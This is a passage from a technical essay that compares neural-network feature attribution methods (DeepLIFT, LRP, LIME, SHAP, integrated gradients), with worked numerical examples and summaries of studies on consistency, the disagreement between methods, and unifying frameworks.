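| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| LRP, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = −1 | (2, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

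(In the last row, each first-layer neuron passes its relevance directly to its only input.)

RevealCancel passes this test but fails on another pair. The functions max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 1) are equal everywhere, and at (3, 1) they have the same four coalition outputs as the running example. RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first. For the second, it splits the inner neuron's rise of 2 into 2.5 and −0.5, and the outer neuron then halves both, giving (1.25, −0.25). Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5) for both versions.

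Some versions of LRP fail much more severely. The z⁺ rule, which is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, assigns relevance only to inputs that contribute positively to a neuron. Suppose a network adds x₁ and 99x₂, then subtracts a second copy of 99x₂, so its output is x₁. At (1, 1), the z⁺ rule gives x₂ a score of 0.99 and x₁ a score of 0.01 because it ignores the subtracted copy.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a similar failure in VGG19, an image classifier. The network receives a grid of images, and each classification head is connected only to the features from its own cell, so the other cells can't influence it. Inserting one extra linear layer leaves the function unchanged, but the z⁺ rule then moves nearly all the attribution to the disconnected cells. The layer was designed to cause this failure, so the result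 doesn't show how often ordinary training produces something similar.

### Why consistency fails

Both of DeepLIFT's score lists satisfy local accuracy, since 1.5 − 0.5 and 2 − 1 both equal 1, and missingness doesn't apply because both features are present. So neither list looks wrong by itself. The list (2, −1) even matches the scores x₁ and x₂ get when x₁ is always added first.

The two networks have identical marginal contributions, so consistency, applied in both directions, requires equal scores. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule violates consistency by giving x₁ a score of 1.5 in one network and 2 in the other. RevealCancel violates it on the second pair.

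Lundberg and Lee inferred from their uniqueness theorem that DeepLIFT must be inconsistent, because it satisfies local accuracy and missingness but doesn't produce the Shapley values. However, the theorem also requires symmetry, so DeepLIFT could violate symmetry instead of consistency. The two networks demonstrate the inconsistency without relying on the theorem.

The SHAP paper writes a score as φᵢ(f, x), where f is a function. If the two networks therefore count as one model, comparing them can't show that DeepLIFT is inconsistent. On that reading, however, DeepLIFT assigns two different values to the same f and x, so it doesn't define φᵢ(f, x) and the consistency property doesn't apply to it.

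Consistency is also stricter than implementation invariance. Integrated gradients depends only on the function, but it uses the function's behavior along the whole path from the baseline to the input. The functions min(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂/3 both output 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four coalitions at (3, 1), so a consistent method must give both the same attributions. Integrated gradients gives (0, 1) for the first and (0.5, 0.5) for the second. It can therefore be computed from enough of a model's outputs, but not from the coalition outputs alone.

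### No kernel can reproduce DeepLIFT

Lundberg and Lee connected LIME with the Shapley values by finding the right kernel for its regression. No single kernel can connect LIME with DeepLIFT in the same way. For both networks, the regression would fit the same four numbers, 0, 2, 0 and 1. With the same kernel, error measure and penalty, it has to return the same scores, so it can match DeepLIFT on at most one of the networks.

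Using a different kernel for each network would recover the attributions. If the regression must match the model at the empty and full coalitions, equal weights on the two single-feature coalitions give (1.5, −0.5). To get (2, −1), the coalition with x₁ alone needs infinitely more weight than the one with x₂ alone. But the outputs don't indicate which kernel to use. Choosing one would require looking inside the network or running DeepLIFT first, in which case the regression adds nothing.

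Sundararajan and colleagues say that LIME satisfies implementation invariance. The additive form therefore covers methods that use different information about the model, and choosing better weights can't remove that difference.

### Deep SHAP as a bridge

Lundberg and Lee had proposed another way to connect DeepLIFT with the Shapley values. Deep SHAP divides a network into simple components, computes Shapley values for each component, and chains the results together with DeepLIFT's multipliers. For a component with input y, the multiplier is

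mᵢ = φᵢ / (yᵢ − E[yᵢ])

where E[yᵢ] is the input's average value, which serves as the baseline. The chain rule then gives an overall multiplier for each input feature. Its score is approximately that multiplier times the feature's difference from its average.

This is fast because the components' Shapley values are easy to compute. Weighted sums are linear, and an activation function such as ReLU has only one input, which is credited with the whole change in output. Max pooling is harder, but Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of inputs. For example, if the inputs are 5, 4 and 0 and their baselines are all zero, their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0.

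For a one-input activation function, however, the Rescale rule also gives the input the whole change. Deep SHAP with a fixed baseline is therefore the same as DeepLIFT in a ReLU network without max pooling. It gives (1.5, −0.5) with the late threshold and (2, −1) with the early one. Each component's Shapley values are correct, but the chained result for the early threshold is wrong by half a unit for each feature.

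*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) works out the connection between DeepLIFT and Shapley values in more detail. A follow-up, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021), describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as an approximation that treats a neuron's inputs as one group, and its RevealCancel rule as one that treats them as two. Using more groups would bring each neuron's attributions closer to its exact Shapley values, but the computation would grow exponentially with the number of groups.

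But computing exact Shapley values for every neuron wouldn't make the whole explanation exact, because the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general. In max(0, max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 1), each neuron has at most one positive and one negative input, so RevealCancel finds each neuron's exact Shapley values. For the whole function, however, it returns (1.25, −0.25), while the Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5).

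### When Deep SHAP is exact

Lundberg and Lee's derivation assumes independent features, so that missing features can be filled in without regard to the present ones, and a linear model, so that the output at the average input can replace an average over many outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that chaining is exact if every component is linear, but linearity isn't necessary. If every nonlinear neuron depends on just one feature, the network has no interactions and Rescale is also exact. Neither case covers the networks people most want explained.

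The two papers by Chen and colleagues also correct the choice of baseline. Lundberg and Lee used the average input, which is not right for nonlinear models. For example, suppose the model is max(0, x), the input is x = 1, and the baseline is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Comparing x with the average baseline, 0, gives a score of 1. Comparing x with each baseline separately gives scores of 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. The second answer is correct, because the model's output of 1 is 0.5 above its average output. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging the Shapley values over single baselines gives the Shapley values for the whole set of baselines, if the method breaks any dependence between the present and missing features.

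With an all-black baseline, missingness forces every black pixel to have a score of zero, even if the object itself is black. Chen and colleagues tested a small image classifier on pictures of a black plane, a black horse and an ostrich. DeepLIFT gave the dark pixels little credit with a black baseline, but a large share when scores were averaged over 1,000 random training images used as baselines. Averaging fixes the baseline problem but not the chaining problem, because each comparison still uses the Rescale rule.

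### How far the scores are from the Shapley values

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies both DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP as biased estimators of Shapley values. A sampling method gets closer to the true values as it draws more samples, but DeepLIFT doesn't sample, so its error can't be reduced this way.

Chen and colleagues explained the output of a single neuron, max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), at 100 random inputs, with features between −1,000 and 1,000 and a baseline of zero, and compared the scores with exact Shapley values. Their modified RevealCancel rule, which changes how the inputs are grouped, was much more accurate than Rescale and modestly more accurate than the original RevealCancel. At an input such as (400, 400, −300, −300), the output rises from 100 at the baseline to 300.

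| Method | Each positive feature | Each negative feature | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 308.3 | −208.3 | 0 |
| RevealCancel | 275 | −175 | 33.3 |
| Rescale | 400 | −300 | 91.7 |

The scores add up to 200 in every row, so checking local accuracy wouldn't detect the errors. Rescale's average error is nearly half the change it is supposed to explain.

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) ran the most informative test on whole networks in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*. They introduced a rival method, DASP, which estimates a feature's average contribution to random coalitions of each size. It passes the mean and variance of the neurons' values through the layers instead of running the network on every coalition. They compared DASP with DeepLIFT and other methods on three tasks, using a zero baseline.

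| Task | Features | Inputs explained | How they obtained the true Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | 100 | exactly, with 262,144 network runs per input |
| Patterns in DNA sequences | 200 positions | 50 | about 800,000 sampling iterations per input |
| Handwritten digits | 784 pixels | 50 | sampling until convergence, about 6 million runs |

Ancona and colleagues measured each method's typical error and how well it ranked the features. DASP came closer to the Shapley values than DeepLIFT did on all three tasks. On the DNA task, the best propagation method was the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel that Shrikumar and colleagues recommend. Ancona and colleagues plot the errors as curves and describe the propagation methods as "fast but coarse". They had an interest in DASP doing well, but the comparison with exact values on the Parkinson's task leaves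 little room for that to have affected the results. They left out Deep SHAP because it would have duplicated Rescale.

Chen and colleagues (2021) tested each method by hiding the features it ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction changed. They didn't measure how far its scores were from the Shapley values. In one test, they explained a system that passes images of digits through a neural network and then a set of decision trees. When they hid the top 10% of pixels, Deep SHAP did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME, and about as well as IME, a sampling method for Shapley values. It was also an order of magnitude faster than the methods that treat the model as a black box. This is good evidence that Deep SHAP finds important pixels quickly, but weaker evidence that its scores are close to the Shapley values, because two methods can choose the same pixels and give them quite different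 scores.

More recently, *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) compared Deep SHAP with exact Shapley values on networks that diagnose errors in quantum computers. With 12 input bits there are only 4,096 coalitions, so exact values are feasible to compute, and the study did so for 14,000 data points, using 1,000 training samples as baselines. It compared how the bits' scores correlate under each method. Deep SHAP seemed to give more credit to one type of error, but the differences didn't change the study's conclusions about the network. This is reassuring for this use, though agreement in the pattern of correlations is a looser standard than agreement in the scores.

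Such measurements are rare because the true values take so much computation to obtain. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that researchers have had to test estimators on toy networks or on other kinds of model, and the results may not carry over to realistic networks. It proposes an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet. The size of Deep SHAP's error on large networks is still mostly unknown. The algorithm could eventually be used to measure it, but the paper presents it as a first step.

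### Should an explanation depend on the network's structure?

DeepLIFT's dependence on the network's internals is a fault only if the explanation is supposed to be about the function the network computes. Someone who wants to know how a particular network works may want different explanations for networks that compute the same function in different ways.

Unlike coalition methods, propagation can also explain a decision that depends on several companies' models without any company revealing its model. Chen and colleagues consider a bank whose loan model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. The bank can attribute its decision to those scores and send the results back, and each company can then attribute its share to the original features. Black-box methods would need access to the entire pipeline, and they wouldn't show how much the bank relied on each score.

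Sundararajan and colleagues reply that many differences in structure are accidental. If a network has more parameters than it needs, training from different random starting points can produce different parameter settings that compute the same function. They argue that explanations shouldn't depend on which setting training reaches. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly warns that the scores may reflect unimportant aspects of the model's structure instead of its decision surface.

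Whether attribution scores should depend on a model's structure depends on what they are for. Scores assigned to internal neurons, or to the fraud and credit scores in the bank's pipeline, have to depend on structure because another implementation might not have those parts. The case is much weaker for scores on the input features. The two threshold networks respond identically to every possible change in x₁ and x₂, so the difference between (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) gives an applicant or a doctor no reason to act differently. The scores aren't much use to an engineer either, who can't tell from (2, −1) where the threshold is.

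A method that uses a network's internals also doesn't necessarily reflect them. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested many propagation methods, including LRP, and found that the explanations from all of them except DeepLIFT were independent of the later layers' parameters. (This can't be true of basic LRP in a ReLU network, where the gradient depends on every layer.) DeepLIFT has the best claim to describe the network's computation.

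Accepting that defence weakens the unification, though, because anyone who wants the scores to reflect the network's structure has to reject consistency. Without consistency, the theorem no longer singles out the Shapley values, and DeepLIFT's departure from them isn't a defect.

The alternative is to keep consistency and treat DeepLIFT as an approximation of the Shapley values, as Deep SHAP does. This is coherent, and it gives DeepLIFT a clear purpose as a fast estimate. Chen and colleagues take roughly this view. They acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to satisfy implementation invariance, and suggest using it for debugging and finding leads to investigate, while high-stakes decisions may call for exact methods or models people can understand directly. But on this view, any part of DeepLIFT's scores that depends on the network's structure, beyond its outputs on the coalitions,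 is error.

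## Do the methods agree in practice?

The methods always agree on a linear model if they all treat a missing feature as zero. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a total capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with investments of $100,000 and $1,000. Multiplying each investment by its weight gives $105,000 and $10,000, and Shapley values, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all return these scores.

The methods no longer all agree if the baseline changes. Suppose the average investor puts $120,000 into the first fund. With the average as the baseline, Shapley values and DeepLIFT attribute 1.05 × (100,000 − 120,000) = −$21,000 to the first investment, while gradient times input still attributes $105,000 to it.

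The basic LRP rule also returns weight times value if the denominator includes the bias and ε is negligible. If the model had a bias of $11,500, leaving it out of the denominator would raise both scores by a tenth, to $115,500 and $11,000. The alpha-beta rule can give different scores even without a bias, as it did in the running example with the −1 removed.

LIME agrees if it sets missing features to zero, keeps every feature, applies no penalty and draws enough copies to determine the regression. The explanation g then fits a linear model perfectly, so the kernel makes no difference. LIME's default for tables doesn't meet these conditions because it sorts feature values into bins, and turning the bins off doesn't help. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that each coefficient is then a slope per standard deviation of the training data. If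 the two investments had standard deviations of $20,000 and $5,000, LIME would give them coefficients of 21,000 and 50,000, ranking the investment with the smaller contribution first.

### The SHAP paper's own tests

Lundberg and Lee ran two studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, assuming that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. In one study, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people divided $5 among three men who had earned it together. The men had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and were paid a dollar for each correct answer by the best scorer. Lundberg and Lee report that people agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, but they give only the most common answer in each study, not how many people chose it.

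The sickness study can't support Shapley values in particular, because any rule that treats the two symptoms alike and divides the whole score between them gives 1 to each.

The profit study is more informative because the reasonable answers differ. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Using the ordinary gradient of the max function, as Ancona and colleagues say DeepLIFT's public code did, assigns all $5 to the first man. People evidently disliked that answer. But dividing the money in proportion to the men's scores gives $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which round to the Shapley values in whole dollars, so the study doesn't show whether people used the reasoning behind the Shapley formula.

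Participants in both studies were asked to assign credit, which built in local accuracy. They were not asked to compare two models, so neither study tested consistency, the property that the argument for Shapley values depends on most. The results mildly support sharing credit between features, but they come from functions simple enough to explain in a sentence or two.

The third test used a network that classifies handwritten digits. For 20 random images, Lundberg and Lee used each method's scores to choose the 20% of pixels to erase to best turn an 8 into a 3. They then erased those pixels and measured how much the log odds changed. Kernel SHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples, and LIME treated every pixel as a separate patch. Estimates closer to the Shapley values did better, and a newer version of DeepLIFT, revised to approximate those values more closely, outperformed the original.

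The two versions of DeepLIFT can be compared most directly, since both explained the same quantity, a normalized version of the layer before the final probabilities. SHAP and LIME explained the model's output, so their advantage over DeepLIFT could come partly from this difference. The test also erases only one set of pixels per image and method, so a method's score depends on which pixels it selects, not on the exact values it gives them.

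All three tests rely on the methods giving different scores. They help assess whether one method in the class is best, and they are evidence against treating LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP as interchangeable.

### Do the scores predict what happens when features are removed?

Ancona and colleagues introduced sensitivity-n, a test that compares the sum of the scores of n features with the change in output when those features are removed. No list of scores passes for every n if the features interact. In the running example, only the occlusion scores, 1 and −1, pass at n = 1. They fail at n = 2 because they sum to 0, while removing both features lowers the output by 1.

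Ancona and colleagues state the condition as linearity, which is slightly too strong for some methods. Their proof assumes that every non-linear model has two features that interact, but x₁² + x₂ is non-linear and its features don't interact. At (3, 2), occlusion gives 9 and 2, which correctly predict the effect of removing either feature or both. Gradient times input gives 18 and 2, so it overstates the effect of removing x₁.

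The correlations between summed scores and actual changes are averages over a thousand inputs per dataset, with n running from one feature to about 80% of them. The models ranged from small digit classifiers with four kinds of activation function to Inception V3. Every method used a zero baseline and none relied on random sampling, so the differences between them come from the methods themselves.

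No method was best overall. Occlusion's correlation is perfect by construction when only one feature is removed (n = 1), but it fell as n grew in every experiment. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and prefer integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for measuring the combined effect of many. On one digit image, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but integrated gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels.

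DeepLIFT gave results very close to those of integrated gradients, except in a recurrent network that multiplies neurons together. LRP is also equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. Together, these findings suggest that the propagation methods resemble one another under conditions that can be stated in advance. The study included neither LIME nor Shapley values, so it can't show whether the resemblance extends to them.

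### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), is the best-known study of conflicting explanations. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features scored highest, the order of those features and the signs of their scores.

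Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that both explanations include |
| Rank agreement | share that also have the same position |
| Sign agreement | share that both include with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | overall order of a chosen set of features |
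| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both put in the same order |

They applied these to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They did not test DeepLIFT or LRP. The data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

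For a neural network that predicted the defendants' risk group from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Sampling error can't explain Kernel SHAP's disagreements, because with seven features Krishna and colleagues could evaluate all 128 coalitions and get exact Shapley values. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This split matches a distinction that Ancona and colleagues had drawn. In the investment example, the gradients of 1.05 and 10 are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, while weight times value shows where the existing capital came from, so both rankings are correct even though they are opposite.

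Disagreement was worse on the loan data, which had 20 features, and worse again on text. For the news classifier, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features. Both methods scored the same image segments, which came from hand-drawn object outlines. Such outlines usually divide a photograph into only a few regions, which probably left little room for disagreement. The pixel-by-pixel correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

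Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the same prediction. The participants saw some disagreement in 96% of cases. When they saw disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it was shown and gradient times input only 7.0%. A third of their reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent, and about another third were that one explanation matched their intuition.

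The paper's most quoted figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, comes from the 14 participants who said they met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal heuristics, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The sample is very small, though the pattern is plausible. The responses also suggest that the SHAP paper's theorem influences which explanation people trust, even when they haven't checked whether its properties matter for their purpose.

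One response has been to change the models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, which lets developers choose how much disagreement to accept. The resulting model may be easier to work with, but this agreement is not evidence that either method explained the original model correctly.

### When LRP stops depending on the prediction

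Two heatmaps can also agree because neither depends on the output it is supposed to explain. Sixt and colleagues showed that several versions of LRP produce such heatmaps, including the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance only through positive contributions.

At each layer, the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices tends to send every starting vector in the same direction. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons and passes 60% of a neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other.

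| Layers passed | Relevance starts at "cat" | Relevance starts at "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the explanations for the two classes are almost identical. Each still sums to the correct total, so checking conservation would not reveal this similarity.

Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs with two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers and measured whether different random starts converged to the same direction. Nearly all the methods converged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. On VGG-16, the z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The common setting α = 2, β = −1 also converged. More extreme settings can avoid convergence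 but give noisy heatmaps.

The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which in these networks is gradient times input. DeepLIFT doesn't converge because its positive and negative contributions can influence each other as they pass backward through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. A common compromise uses the basic rule in the final layers and the alpha-beta rule below them. With this combination on VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the heatmaps, but mostly by making them stronger or weaker in different places.

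*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reads these heatmaps more charitably, as representations of the input information used in a decision rather than scores of the inputs. If that reading is right, the heatmaps may still be useful as pictures, but putting their values into an additive explanation would be a mistake.

### Transformers

Most of these tests predate the widespread use of transformers, the networks behind current language models. LRP needs new rules for transformers because their attention layers, which set how much each word draws on the others, multiply internal quantities together. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two such rules. AttnLRP divides relevance between the attention weights and the values they multiply, while CP-LRP passes it only through the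 values.

Splitting a product's score equally between its two factors makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. Computing (x₁x₂)x₃ gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. When two small attention networks computed the same function in these two ways, AttnLRP's scores for them had a correlation of only 0.79.

You et al. also compared the methods with leave-one-out scores (occlusion) on BERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews. The removal score below is the difference between the results of deleting the least relevant words first and deleting the most relevant first. Higher is better.

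| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short reviews | Same, long reviews | Removal score, short reviews | Same, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On short reviews, CP-LRP scores much better on one measure and slightly worse on the other. Leave-one-out isn't a neutral standard either. For x₁x₂x₃, it gives each feature 24, for a total of 72, whereas the Shapley values are 8 each. A low correlation therefore shows that two methods differ, but not which one is wrong.

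Other recent comparisons also found differences between methods. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a version of integrated gradients to rank language models' written explanations by how well they matched the words that had influenced the answer. Over 10,880 examples, the two methods picked the same best explanation only about 20% of the time. Training a model to score well under one method did little to improve its score under the other. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that Shapley-based scores did best on its language tasks, followed by gradient methods, and that scores based only on attention did much worse.

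Attribution is also difficult for models that write text one word at a time. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), it has to cover every step of the generation, and noise can build up along the way.

Attribution methods can agree with one another without matching a feature's real effect on the model. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends checking whether several methods support an explanation, after finding that two SHAP methods and LIME showed similar patterns for the main features in loan data, though they sometimes differed in sign or size. But *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored features extracted from inside a language model, then switched features off or amplified them to measure their real effects. The attribution methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with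 one another but agreed poorly with the measured effects. Some of the models it explained were linear, and SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input nearly coincide on linear models, so their agreement there was weak evidence that they were right.

### How much disagreement comes from the settings?

Sarpong and Commey trace many conflicts between methods to choices that papers leave unstated, such as the baseline and how a method perturbs the input. These choices can also produce conflicts within a single method. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) covered parts of radar images to explain a network that detects floods in them. Changing the shape of the covered patches, or the values that replaced them, could produce contradictory heatmaps. Schlegel and Hänsch also discuss a 2025 study by Pihlgren and Främling, whose results suggest that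 the choice of patches and sampling can matter more than the attribution method.

Patel trained a random forest to predict income, rounded each person's age to one of 3, 5 or 10 values, and explained the same 120 predictions before and after rounding. He also measured sampling error directly by repeating each method on unchanged data. Rounding changed Kernel SHAP's score for age by more than this error in all six conditions, but LIME's in only two. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, perhaps partly because it used 5,000 inputs per explanation, while Kernel SHAP used 60,000 (1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each). In this case, the settings affected the sizes of the scores much more than the order of the features, which hardly changed (median rank correlation above 0.979).

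None of these studies compares LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and exact Shapley values on the same network with the same baseline. The running example allows this comparison, with the baseline at (0, 0) and every coalition included rather than sampled.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale (late threshold) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale (early threshold) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
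| LRP, basic rule | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LIME, weights that halve | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| LIME, image kernel | 1.001 | −0.999 | 0.002 |

These explanations agree perfectly on all six of Krishna and colleagues' measures, because each ranks x₁ first with a positive score and x₂ second with a negative one. Yet the score of x₁ varies by a factor of three, and the sum of the scores ranges from almost 0 to 2. Measures based on rank and sign suit the way data scientists read explanations, but they don't measure the sizes and totals of the scores, which are central to the additive form.

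The methods can also disagree about signs when their settings match. In the sickness example, the Shapley values are positive and the scores from LIME's image kernel are negative, although both come from the same four outputs. More samples wouldn't remove the disagreement, because Shapley values divide up the output, while LIME approximates the model near the input.

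## Do other frameworks unify these methods better?

The additive form covers LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP, but it also covers any other list of scores. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several frameworks that group attribution methods by how they compute their scores. We can judge each framework by whether it covers the three methods, whether it excludes any plausible method, and whether it implies anything about the methods that wasn't built into it. The last test is the hardest to pass, and a framework that passes it saves us from studying every method separately.

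### One gradient formula with different slopes

To compute a network's gradient, the chain rule multiplies the weights and the slopes of the activation functions along each path from an input to the output, then adds up the paths. Ancona and colleagues keep the weights and paths but allow another number g(z) in place of each slope. With r for the baseline, the score of feature i is

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × Σ over paths from i to the output of [product of the weights × product of the g(z)]

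where z is the total input to a neuron. The table gives g for an activation function h that takes the value h(z⁰) at the baseline. In the running example, max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) at (3, 1), only the output neuron makes a difference. Its total input is −1 at the baseline and 1 at x.

| Method | What replaces the slope | Value at the output neuron | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | nothing: g = h′(z) | 1 | (3, −1) |
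| LRP, basic rule | h(z) / z | 1/1 = 1 | (3, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | [h(z) − h(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰) | 1/2 | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Integrated gradients | nothing, but the path sum is an average over the line from r to x | 0 on the first half of the line, 1 on the second | (1.5, −0.5) |

This covers one version of DeepLIFT and one of LRP. LIME is absent because it never uses a slope.

The formula does rule things out. For the single neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1), the scores at (3, 1) must be in the ratio 3 to −1, whatever number replaces the slope. Occlusion gives 1 and −1, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 gives 2 and −0.5, so neither method fits. (An arbitrary g would leave more freedom in a deeper network, but Ancona and colleagues specify g for each method.)

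It also implies that LRP may have trouble with activation functions that are nonzero at zero. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, outputs 0.69 at zero, so the ratio h(z)/z becomes very large near zero, as it does for the sigmoid. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed with both. They suggested the ratio as a likely cause after seeing the failure, but they could have predicted the problem from the formula.

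The formula also suggests that DeepLIFT should resemble integrated gradients, because both use average slopes. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale is the same as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. The methods can differ over several layers because the product of average slopes need not equal the average of their product. In the early-threshold network from the implementation-invariance test, Rescale's average slopes of 2/3 and 1 give x₁ a score of 2. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5, because the two neurons are active together on only half of the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1).

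The framework also makes LRP easier to implement. Deep-learning libraries already apply the chain rule, so a programmer can get LRP scores by overriding the slope of the activation function. Ancona and colleagues do this in five lines of code.

### Taking features away

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes a class of removal-based explanations, which take groups of features away from a model and measure the effect. Three choices, which can be combined freely, specify a method: how it removes features, which behavior of the model it explains, and how it summarizes the results.

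LIME for images and Kernel SHAP both explain a model's prediction, but they handle missing features and summarize the results differently. LIME replaces missing patches with default values and fits an additive model, while Kernel SHAP averages the missing features over training data and uses Shapley values. Changing LIME's kernel would remove only the difference in how they summarize.

In the running example, we can hold two choices fixed, by setting missing features to zero and explaining the prediction, and vary the summary.

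| Summary | A method that uses it | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the full input | Occlusion | 1 | −1 |
| Include one feature on its own | Univariate predictors | 2 | 0 |
| Average output when the feature is present | RISE, for images | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | SHAP | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Additive model, with weights that halve | LIME | 1.33 | −0.67 |

(The RISE row gives all coalitions equal weight. Univariate predictors normally train a separate model for each feature and measure its accuracy.)

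Changing the behavior being explained can matter even more. Suppose the correct answer at (3, 1) is 0 and we explain the model's accuracy, measured as negative squared error. The four coalitions have values of 0, −4, 0 and −1, and the Shapley values are −2.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. The signs reverse because x₁ moves the output away from the correct answer and x₂ moves it back.

Covert and colleagues place 26 methods in this class, including some that don't fit the additive form because they select a subset of features instead of scoring each one. They apply their definition a little loosely by including LIME for tables, which they acknowledge doesn't fully remove features. The definition requires a model with features removed to ignore the original values of those features, but LIME for tables draws a replacement from a different bin, so the replacement depends on which bin the original value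 was in.

DeepLIFT and LRP are not among the 26 methods. Covert and colleagues mention both as background and note that many methods don't rely on removing features. Although DeepLIFT compares the input with a baseline, which amounts to removing every feature at once, the framework can't include it because no summary of the coalition outputs can reproduce its scores, just as no kernel could.

A one-feature model is enough to exclude basic LRP. When x rises from a baseline of 0 to 3, max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 3) both rise from 0 to 3, but LRP gives x a score of 3 in the first and 6 in the second.

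Lundberg and Lee, two of the paper's three authors, also made the 2017 claim. They still credit the 2017 paper with showing that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP "are all related to SHAP", so this isn't a retraction, but "related" is weaker than "unifies". The class they later helped define, based on what the methods do, includes LIME and SHAP but not DeepLIFT or LRP. I think this class is a better guide to what the methods have in common than the additive form is.

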